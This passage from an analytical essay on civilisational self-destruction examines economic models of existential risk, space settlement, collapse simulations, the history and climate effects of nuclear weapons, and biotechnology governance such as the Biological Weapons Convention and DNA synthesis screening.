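Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer the best-developed argument that the risk would fall. They assume that new technology always makes the world more dangerous unless society spends on safety. Each year a planner decides how much consumption to give up to reduce the risk. While a society is poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to its members, so they accept the new dangers. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The risk rises and then falls, a shape economists call a Kuznets curve.

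In their main model the hazard rate is

h = c × A^α × x^β,

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps, and c, α and β are positive constants. Actual consumption is A × x. If β is greater than α, a society can make itself safer by holding its consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. If β is smaller, the risk keeps growing unless people give up more and more of what they have, and in the end nearly all of it.

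Lasting survival also requires that each time consumption doubles, the value of one more unit falls by more than half. Otherwise, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that catastrophe is certain even if the planner makes the best possible choices. They consider it realistic to assume that the value falls this fast because economists' estimates for humans tend to support it. The value might fall more slowly for another species, so the model gives no general reason to expect other species to survive.

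Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with a present risk of about 0.1 per cent a year, chosen to match a much-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. In their example, the risk rises for about another 25 years, then starts to fall, eventually by about 0.4 per cent a year. The chance of lasting survival from today is then about 65 per cent. These figures are not a forecast, because they picked some of the other values to make the curve easy to see.

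They also conclude that faster growth often makes lasting survival more likely. If the danger comes from technologies that already exist, a society that stops developing stays in danger for ever, whereas one that develops faster spends less time at each dangerous stage. In their example, skipping ahead ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

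Speed matters much less if the danger comes from inventing each new technology, like drawing a ball from Bostrom's urn. Drawing the same balls faster doesn't necessarily change the chance that one of them is black, and the safest course is to stop drawing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a paper on the pace of AI development, includes both kinds of risk. In one scenario, the assumed chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, with half of the total hazard depending on time and half on progress. If developers moved twice as fast and nothing else changed, the time-dependent hazard would halve and the progress-dependent hazard would stay the same, so the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 65 per cent.

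### Thorstad's objection

The idea that risk will rise and then fall permanently is a version of Sagan's time of perils. The philosopher Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that people who think the present risk is very high have given too little reason to expect such a fall. They usually blame the risk on new technology, but future technology will probably be much more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise.

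He is mainly interested in the value of reducing extinction risk, but his model also shows what long survival would take. If the risk during the perils is 20 per cent per century, a civilisation has a 64 per cent chance of surviving two centuries of them, an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten, and about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty. The risk afterwards must also be very low. At 1 per cent per century, a civilisation that survived the perils would last only another 10,000 years on average. To last a million years on average, it would need a risk of 0.01 per cent per century, which is 1/2,000 of the risk during the perils.

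Sagan hoped that people would become wise enough to handle their new powers. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how wisdom would reduce the risk by so much. He takes political unity as an example. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people would care about twenty times as many people if it cared about everyone instead of only its own citizens, but he doubts that this would make it try hard enough to reduce the risk by that much. He may underestimate the effect of unity, which could also remove the rivalry behind arms races, though accidents would remain a danger.

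Thorstad thinks the economic argument is probably the best one for a time of perils. He criticises an earlier model, which Aschenbrenner published alone under the same title, because its risk comes from consumption. People who fear engineered diseases think the risk comes from technology, and a society can't always make itself safe by moving workers into safety work. To stop a large asteroid, for instance, it would first have to invent a way of deflecting one, which could itself be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their newer model meets this criticism. Its hazard rate does depend on technology, but the model still assumes that spending can always buy enough safety.

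Thorstad also doubts that real governments would spend the best possible amount on safety. A country that reduces the risk of extinction pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so each country would rather leave the spending to others. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise warns that a lack of coordination could prevent the risk from falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad enough policy could overturn their conclusions.

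Wealth may make people want more safety, but they still need institutions that can provide it. If the annual risk of self-destruction starts at 0.1 per cent and rises steadily by 0.1 percentage points every century because nobody can agree on what to do, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 0.25 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if the risk stays constant.

Thorstad argues that nobody has shown the risk will fall far enough. That is a good reason not to count on survival, but it doesn't establish lethality, which would require showing that in most civilisations the risk won't fall far enough.

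### Would settling space help?

A species that settled several worlds could last even if no single world became safer. Sotos accepts this and says each planet should count as a separate civilisation with its own values of E and P.

Settling a fixed number of worlds extends a species' survival less than one might expect. Suppose a species has ten settlements, each with an independent hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, and never replaces the ones it loses. The chance that at least one survives 1,000 years is about 99 per cent. Over 10,000 years it is about one in 2,200. On average, the last settlement dies after about 2,900 years, less than three times the average for a single world.

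The result is very different if settlements found new ones. Suppose each world lasts 1,000 years on average and founds another about every 500 years. A species that starts with one world has an even chance of lasting indefinitely, and one that starts with ten has about a 99.9 per cent chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰). A species can last indefinitely without making any world safer, as long as it founds worlds faster than it loses them.

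This protection works only if disasters strike each world separately. With even a 0.01 per cent yearly chance of a disaster that destroys every world at once, the species will last at most 10,000 years on average. Thorstad points out that space settlement is good protection against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but most people who think the risk is high worry more about dangers people create. Someone who could release a disease across the whole Earth might also be able to get it to Mars. Thorstad mentions Ćirković's argument that the speed of light would give distant star systems years of warning, but replies that humans won't be spread that widely for many millennia.

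Sotos's filter also depends on how soon civilisations can settle other planets. He expects them to develop advanced biotechnology first, because interstellar travel is much harder. But 37 per cent of the civilisations in his main example survive the first 1,000 years. If all of these could establish independent, growing settlements by then, biotechnology would have eliminated fewer than two-thirds of civilisations. For only one in 10²⁴ to get through the filter, civilisations would have to remain unable to spread for tens of thousands of years.

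### Collapse and recovery

Most of these calculations treat a catastrophe as final. In *Civilization Collapse–Recovery Dynamics and Detectability*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) model societies that can recover. They simulate ten scenarios for Earth's future from earlier work by Haqq-Misra and colleagues, running each one 200 times over 1,000 years.

In each simulated year, technology improves a little and the society uses up some of its resources. It collapses if the resources run out or if a random disaster strikes. It then loses some of its technology, lies dormant for a period, and starts again with part of its original resources.

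Only two scenarios never collapse. "Golden Age" is a stable, egalitarian society with plenty of resources, and in "Out of Eden" people live in harmony with nature and machines. "Transhumanism", in which people merge with their technology, avoids collapse in about two-thirds of its runs. The other seven scenarios collapse in every run.

The two successes were certain from the start, because Blanco and colleagues set both the risk of disaster and the use of resources to zero. For "Transhumanism" they set the yearly risk at 0.05 per cent and provided far more resources than it could use up. The constant-risk formula alone gives it a 61 per cent chance of avoiding collapse for 1,000 years, close to what they found. They say that their values for collapse and recovery are assumptions, not observations. They also assumed that some forms of government recover better than others, so the simulation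 is not evidence that they do.

The scenarios are more informative about recovery. "Living with the Land" uses up its resources in about 240 years. After each collapse it lies dormant for about a century and gets back only a tenth of its original resources, which last 24 years. It is active 38 per cent of the time. "Ouroboros" also collapses in every run, but it recovers about a third of its resources and is active 87 per cent of the time. In most scenarios that collapse, the share of resources recovered and how fast the society uses them matter more than the risk of disaster. The exception is "Sword of Damocles", where disasters are the main cause of collapse.

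Vartan (2026), in *A 1,000-Year Simulation Reveals What Could Save Civilization From Collapse*, reports practical suggestions from the simulation, such as using fewer resources and storing the knowledge survivors would need. These are sensible precautions, but the headline is too strong for a model whose important values are all assumed.

Recovery could greatly extend a civilisation's life. If catastrophes have a yearly probability of 0.1 per cent and a society can recover from nine out of ten of them, it will last about 10,000 years on average instead of 1,000. We can't use the simulation to judge whether nine out of ten is realistic, because its societies always recover. Recovery also brings back the danger, since people who rebuild their laboratories and arsenals will regain the power to destroy themselves. If the yearly probability of catastrophe doesn't fall after each recovery, a later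 catastrophe will eventually end the civilisation.

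## What does the nuclear case show?

The history of nuclear weapons provides a real case to compare with these models. Historians can date almost every step in the growth of the arsenals and the attempts to control them, so the case is a good test of reach, asymmetry and lag. But it covers only one species, which was fighting a world war when it built the first weapons.

### Seven years from discovery to use

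In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Over Christmas the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released a great deal of energy. In August 1945, less than seven years after the experiment, American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Estimates of the number of people killed by the end of that year range from 110,000 to 210,000.

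The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Spies had helped, but Bostrom notes that the Soviet programme would have succeeded without them within another year or two. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that released about 700 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 warheads.

Nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles and the rest were retired. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and more than 2,000 of those were on high alert. The total is a little over a sixth of the peak, but Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) finds that military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads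 in a year. SIPRI expects the total to start rising too, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while states deploy new ones faster.

Humans built nuclear weapons very quickly once they had made the key discovery, and defences have lagged behind the weapons for eight decades. The Trump administration plans a missile defence called Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. There is little reason to think it could stop a large Russian attack, because an attacker can respond by adding warheads.

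### Attempts at control

Physicists first tried to keep fission research secret before anyone had a bomb. Szilard's appeal for secrecy failed when Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its results on chain reactions in the spring of 1939. American physicists later stopped publishing, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from American journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

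Officials also produced a serious plan for international control within a year of Hiroshima. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main scientific voice, reported in March 1946. The same mines and plants could supply either power stations or bombs, so the committee expected that inspectors of national programmes would constantly have to investigate suspicions. It therefore proposed that an international authority should own or run all the dangerous activities and leave only the harmless ones to individual countries. If a government then seized a plant, other countries would know and would have some time to respond before it had a weapon.

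The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side was asking the other to take the greater risk, and Stalin was already building a bomb of his own. By the end of the year the plan had effectively failed.

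The committee understood the technology well, so this failure doesn't fit a simple picture in which institutions lag because of ignorance. It happened because two governments didn't trust each other, and a species with only one government wouldn't have needed that trust.

The next large step, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, did not come into force until 1970, more than 24 years after Hiroshima. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built. The treaty probably helped, though alliances and the cost of a bomb also discouraged many countries.

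Washington and Moscow also agreed to limit their arsenals from 1972 onwards, but the world total kept rising for another fourteen years. The deep cuts came with the end of the Cold War. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) traces the later treaties to New START, which the two countries signed in 2010. It allowed each of them 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further.

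New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) point out in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that this left the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. They mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Moscow says that it offered to keep the warhead limits for another year and that Washington never replied, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. In May, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

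On 19 November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen. In a joint statement, they repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The statement sets no deadline and doesn't commit anyone to a treaty (Gulf News, *'No winners in nuclear war'*). China, which has about 620 warheads, wants the two larger nuclear powers to make substantial cuts before it accepts limits. Trump said, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them" (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*).

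The premise that governance lags behind destructive power describes 1945 to 1986 fairly well. It doesn't describe the next 25 years or so, when the arsenals shrank and inspectors from each side visited the other's bases, or the period after that, when governance got worse. The knowledge of how to build a warhead remains after a treaty expires, so a species that brought its weapons under control would have to keep them under control.

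### Could a nuclear war destroy the species that fought it?

Humans have met the dual-use threshold with nuclear weapons only if a nuclear war could destroy humanity. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015) lists nuclear war among the ways a civilisation might eliminate itself completely, but the explosions alone could not kill everyone. The paper puts the world's arsenals at about 6,000 megatons, which would be about 40 tonnes of TNT per square kilometre if spread evenly over Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land. Real attackers would aim at cities and military bases and would not hit most of the land.

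The argument that nuclear war could destroy a civilisation therefore depends mostly on the effects of smoke. Burning cities produce soot, which absorbs sunlight. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. The ground below gets darker and colder, and harvests fail in countries that took no part in the war.

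In 1983 Richard Turco, Sagan and three colleagues modelled a war of 5,000 megatons and found that the interiors of continents could freeze even in summer. In a companion paper, Paul Ehrlich and other biologists wrote that human extinction "cannot be excluded". Later models in the 1980s showed less extreme cooling, but still enough to be catastrophic.

The most detailed death estimates come from a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues, who modelled how different amounts of soot would affect climate, crops and fisheries. The table gives four of their cases. The first three are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is mainly between the United States and Russia.

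| Warheads | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These figures assume that countries stop trading food and that each feeds as many of its own people as it can. Outcomes might be better if governments kept some trade going, or much worse if order broke down. The larger wars would also require a lot of warheads. India and Pakistan together have far fewer than 500, and 4,400 is more than all states combined have deployed.

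Researchers disagree more about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the 100-warhead war and found that too little soot would rise that high to cool the climate much. Robock and others replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled a thinly built suburb, which has much less to burn than the centre of a South Asian city.

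Real fires give mixed evidence about nuclear winter. Hiroshima burned in a firestorm, but Nagasaki didn't. Sagan warned in 1991 that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt harvests in Asia, but the smoke stayed too low to do so. In 2017, however, smoke from forest fires in British Columbia rose to about 23 kilometres because the sun warmed the soot in it, and satellites tracked it for eight months.

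Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains the dispute largely by where the scientists work. University researchers tend to find severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from a larger nuclear programme, tend to doubt it. The pattern is real and goes back to the quarrel between Sagan and Teller in the 1980s. But we can't work out how high soot rises from where a scientist works, and not every finding fits the pattern. In 2020, a team at Livermore, a weapons laboratory, found that soot from a regional war could reach the stratosphere if the cities held enough fuel.

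*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent National Academies review requested by the US Congress, offers four scenarios for future modelling, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The committee assumed that a country at war would fire about half its stockpile and keep the rest. It did no modelling of its own and didn't connect any scenario to an outcome, so the review neither confirms nor refutes the figures in the table. Its scope also excluded radioactive fallout.

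The National Academies committee judges that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about the fires that would send smoke into the atmosphere and about how societies would respond. Errors at each step carry over into the next. The committee considers the wars that are plausible today far smaller than those in the 1980s studies. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

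On this evidence, extinction looks unlikely. Even in Xia's worst case, billions of people would survive the first two years, and Australia and New Zealand would fare much better than most countries. A war could kill 15 per cent of the world's population, Bostrom's lower threshold, but only if the smoke rises, because direct deaths in the largest war come to less than 5 per cent. A long economic collapse could also meet Bostrom's definition with fewer deaths. It is harder to say whether survivors could ever rebuild an industrial society, since no study has modelled anything like it with real data.

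### Was it luck?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If that was mostly luck, humans have had more destructive power than they could reliably control. If something about the weapons or the politics made nuclear war very unlikely, that power may never have exceeded their ability to control it by much, or at all.

Those who think luck has prevented nuclear war can point to close calls such as the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American ships were dropping practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one officer's account, the exhausted captain ordered his crew to get the torpedo ready, and Vasily Arkhipov, a more senior officer who happened to be on board, talked him out of it. Other Soviet officers doubted parts of the story. Kennedy later put the chance that the Soviets would have gone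 to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even", without knowing that they already had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system warned that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five, and reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov's judgement mattered, but he had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might well have waited for radar to confirm the attack.

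A false alarm in 1979 looks more reassuring. Someone fed a training exercise into the live computers of the American warning system, which showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly, found nothing, and stood down within minutes. The incident is evidence both of how easily the system could fail and of how well the cross-checks worked.

In a 2013 paper in *The Nonproliferation Review*, Carl Lundgren used this kind of record to estimate that the first 66 years of the nuclear age carried a 61 per cent chance of a nuclear war, or about 1.4 per cent a year. If one such war in ten would ruin civilisation permanently, the hazard rate would be about 0.14 per cent a year, close to the figure Sotos uses in his main example. The one in ten is only an illustration, and Lundgren's estimate depends on judgements about how close each crisis came to war.

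The 81 years without a nuclear war are only weak evidence that the annual risk is low. If the risk were 1.4 per cent a year, the chance of going that long without one would be about 32 per cent (0.986⁸¹). At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be about 92 per cent. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about three to one, and even that ratio is not corrected for survivorship bias, since only survivors can calculate it.

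The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that luck had little to do with the absence of nuclear war. He argued that leaders often start conventional wars because they think they can win with acceptable losses. With nuclear weapons they can't expect this, he thought, because a few warheads that survive the first strike are enough to destroy the attacker's cities, and even a foolish leader can understand that. In 1981 he even argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might make the world more peaceful.

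If Waltz was right, this is a problem for the convergence argument. Fear of retaliation is a restraint on dangerous technology, and in his account the weapons themselves produce it. Much of the governance would then arrive when a second country built the bomb, so it would not have to catch up later. Nuclear winter, if it is real, strengthens the restraint. Sagan argued that even an attacker who met no retaliation would later starve because of the smoke from its own attack, which nuclear winter researchers now call self-assured destruction.

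Deterrence can influence leaders' decisions, but it offers much less protection against false alarms, such as a warning system mistaking sunlight for a missile launch. It also assumes that the threatened country knows who attacked it. The India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025 supports both sides of the argument. Indian forces hit Pakistani air and missile bases that SIPRI thinks probably have nuclear roles, although under Waltz's theory India had strong reasons to avoid such strikes. Both governments then took steps to keep the fighting from escalating.

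John Mueller, another political scientist, agreed that the peace was no accident but thought nuclear weapons had little to do with it. In a 1988 article he argued that the Second World War had already turned the major powers against another great war, and that the winners were broadly content with what they had. He compared adding nuclear weapons to moving someone from a fifth-floor window to a fiftieth-floor one, since the fall would be worse but no sane person would jump from either.

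Mueller's explanation is hard to extend to other species, because it depends on who won a particular war and how people remembered it. Waltz's should apply to any species whose leaders fear losing what they have, as long as few of them own the weapon. The luck explanation also applies fairly widely, since any species will build warning systems that sometimes fail. The record supports only a tentative judgement, but the two structural accounts seem to fit the absence of deliberate attacks better than they fit the near misses, which were mostly accidents and misunderstandings.

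### Uranium on other worlds

Physics makes nuclear energy available everywhere. The particles in a nucleus are most tightly bound in elements of medium weight, such as iron and nickel, so splitting very heavy nuclei or joining very light ones releases energy. On any planet, splitting all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium releases nearly 20 million times as much energy as exploding a kilogram of TNT.

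The difficulty of getting the right material is not. Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, and only the rare one, uranium-235, can easily sustain a chain reaction. It has a half-life of 704 million years, while uranium-238 has a half-life of 4.47 billion, so the useful isotope disappears faster. If r is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238, its value t billion years ago was

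r = 0.00725 × 2^(t/0.704 − t/4.47),

where 0.00725 is the ratio today. When Earth formed, 4.5 billion years ago, the second factor was about 42, which gives a ratio of 0.30. The share of uranium-235 in all uranium is r/(1 + r), or about 23 per cent. The same formula gives the other values in the table.

| Time | Uranium-235 in natural uranium |
|---|---|
| 4.5 billion years ago | 23% |
| 1.7 billion years ago | 3% |
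| Today | 0.72% |
| 1 billion years from now | 0.3% |
| 2 billion years from now | 0.14% |

Humans appeared when the share of uranium-235 in natural uranium was low enough to make building a bomb a vast industrial project. This is largely why only governments have built one.

A species that developed on a younger world would find uranium with a higher share of uranium-235. At 3 per cent, a reactor can run on ordinary water and uranium straight from the ground. This happened naturally at Oklo in Gabon, where chain reactions began in rich, groundwater-soaked ore nearly two billion years ago and continued on and off for hundreds of thousands of years. Miners on such a world might discover nuclear energy by accident, long before they had a theory of it.

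At 23 per cent, the uranium would already exceed the 20 per cent threshold at which international inspectors class it as highly enriched. The hardest industrial barrier to a bomb would be much lower, and far more groups might get past it. That would be a step towards Bostrom's "easy nukes", and it would weaken Waltz's deterrence, which depends on bombs having few owners. But engineers are unlikely to exist on such a young planet. On Earth they took almost 4.5 billion years to appear, and the oxygen that fires and furnaces need took more than two billion years to begin building up.

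On an older planet, nuclear weapons would come later or be harder to build. If a species first studied uranium when its planet was 6.5 billion years old, it would have to process about five times as much as humans do to get the same amount of uranium-235. A reactor running on unenriched uranium, like the one Fermi built in Chicago in 1942, wouldn't work, which would also rule out the simplest way to make plutonium. Building a hydrogen bomb wouldn't avoid the problem, because it needs a fission explosion to set it off. The species could still enrich uranium, but that might take most of its industry, and the fewer groups that can build a weapon, the easier it is for them to agree on controlling it.

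A planet's age is only a rough guide to its uranium, because uranium forms in events such as collisions between neutron stars, and another planet might have started with a different mixture of isotopes or with very little uranium. Water and rock also have to concentrate it into ores worth mining.

The damage from a nuclear war would vary between species too. The amount of smoke depends on how readily cities burn, and the severity of famine depends on how much food a society has stored. A species that lived in stone tunnels and kept five years of food might survive as a civilisation even if a war destroyed many of its cities. The same warheads would give a much smaller D for such a species.

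### Eight months before the war

Hahn and Strassmann discovered nuclear fission about eight months before Germany invaded Poland. The timing mattered because fear of a German bomb led the American government to spend about two billion dollars on a project that might have failed. Many of the scientists had joined for the same reason, but most of them kept working after Germany surrendered.

The discovery of fission could easily have come at another time. Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split it, but the physicists thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone took her seriously.

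In a settled peace, the bomb would probably have taken much longer to develop. A government with no enemy to race would have had little reason to pay for it, and physicists would have discussed the principle openly. Engineers might have built power stations first. Governments could then have considered something like the Acheson-Lilienthal plan before any country had a bomb, so none would have had to give up an advantage to join.

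More time might also have made control harder. Power stations would have spread the equipment and training to many countries, and if relations had worsened, several of them could have rushed to build a weapon at once. A peacetime discovery would have improved the odds of control only if governments had used the time, and the record of Szilard's twelve years isn't encouraging.

The bad timing was also unsurprising for that period. Nobody could have discovered fission this way before 1932, when James Chadwick identified the neutron. A random date between then and 1950 has about a 60 per cent chance of falling in the Second World War or the five years before it. The chance would be tiny for a species that fought great wars once in a thousand years. Discovering fission five years earlier wouldn't necessarily have been better, because if Fermi had understood his results in 1934, Hitler's government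 would have had five years of peace to work on them.

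## What does the biotechnology case show?

Engineered disease makes a better case for universality than the bomb does, mainly because every inhabited planet has biology, while some may have little uranium. This is also the main reason Sotos built his model of short-lived civilisations on engineered disease.

Biological agents also copy themselves. A state that wants to do more damage with nuclear weapons has to build more of them, whereas a germ multiplies in the people it infects. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval for general use in Western countries. That was far faster than usual, but it would have been too late against infections that kept doubling every week. In practice, people who hear about a deadly disease avoid each other, which slows its spread long before anyone has a vaccine.

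The tools are also cheap. The project that read the first human genome took 13 years and cost about $2.7 billion, while a laboratory can now read one in a few days for less than $1,000. Enriching uranium still takes a large plant that inspectors can look for, but biology has no single scarce material for them to guard.

Medicine needs the same knowledge. A country can do without nuclear reactors by burning coal, but if it gave up microbiology it would lose vaccines and antibiotics. A species that laid ten thousand eggs a year might put less effort into saving each of its young, but it would still want to protect its crops and animals from disease, and that would lead it to build much the same laboratories.

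None of this shows that biotechnology has already brought humans to the threshold. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, and the 1918 flu killed around 50 million, or just under 3 per cent of the world's population. No known disease could kill everyone, and it is uncertain how much worse an engineered one could be.

### Asilomar and the Biological Weapons Convention

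In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking other scientists to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Researchers had learned to do this only a year or two earlier, and the work had hurt nobody. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments with a higher suspected risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them as experience suggested that most of the experiments were safe.

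Asilomar is a counterexample to the claim that governance lags behind technology, because the precautions came before any known accident. But it was a fairly easy case, since only a small number of laboratories could do the work and the scientists who proposed the pause were pausing their own research. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and the NIH guidelines were binding only on institutions that took NIH money.

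Governments had dealt with weapons separately, through the Biological Weapons Convention, which they adopted in 1972 and which came into force in 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents for offensive use. The Convention has 189 parties but no binding verification system (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Armes biologiques*, 2026). States exchange information mainly through yearly declarations about their civilian work.

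The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians. Soon after signing, it expanded a secret weapons programme and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made drugs and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the American government suspected that a weapons plant was the source but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that military work had caused the outbreak.

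States banned biological weapons just as genetic engineering was beginning, so the formal ban came early, but they had no way to detect violations. Under New START, inspectors could visit a base and count nuclear warheads. Biological weapons are harder to inspect for, because a vaccine factory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons factory.

Negotiators spent more than six years on a verification agreement before the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. States are now trying again. By September 2026 their working group had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a conference in 2027, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Delegations had made progress on a system for reviewing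 new science, but they still disagreed over when a state may refuse to export biological materials and equipment. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that new measures must also cover threats that involve artificial intelligence, agriculture and materiel.

A dispute in April 2026 shows why the lack of inspectors matters. Dmitri Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and its allies of breaking the Convention through more than 300 laboratories around the world. La Nouvelle Tribune points out that he offered no documented evidence. The Convention has no routine way to settle such disputes, which makes it hard for an honest government to clear its name and allows a dishonest one to use the uncertainty to hide violations.

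### Bird flu and mail-order DNA

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread between mammals. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, though milder cases may have gone unnoticed. Supporters said the research would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early. Critics feared that a laboratory accident or a hostile reader could start the pandemic the work was supposed to prevent.

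That December an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details. Flu researchers began a voluntary pause in January 2012, and in March the board changed its mind after reading revised versions. Both papers had come out in full by the end of June. Most of this argument took place after the experiments were finished, when the only decision left was who could read about them.

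The United States has since changed its rules several times. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) bars federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways and could do serious harm to society. An institution that fails to recognise and report such work can lose access to federal life-science funding for up to five years. Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist and long-standing critic of experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, says in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the ban covers them.

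Other specialists think the ban goes too far and worry that it will leave countries less prepared for natural outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The article gave mid-November as the planned start date. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and an earlier suspension of potentially dangerous projects continues until they do. By the policy's own account, stopping privately funded work would take a new law, a gap similar to the one the NIH guidelines left fifty years ago.

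Governance has been even slower for synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from specialist companies. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) start their history in 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus made the danger clear. They describe the later US response as a series of reactive steps by government and private bodies. At first, companies screened orders voluntarily.

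On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, fifteen months after its own deadline. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must check both the order and the customer. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory will also have to block any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, about 25 years after the poliovirus work.

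NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy doesn't cover buyers who use private money. Suppliers who serve only those buyers have little reason to pay for screening, and careful firms have to compete with them on price. Two bills in Congress would extend the checks to the whole American market. Industry opposition doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter in which leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of four AI companies call for such a law.

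Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on rules of their own. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that American requirements could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to sell to American customers. That would be an easy form of global governance, but it depends on one market being too large to ignore, and a species with two hundred markets of equal size couldn't count on it.

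### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed

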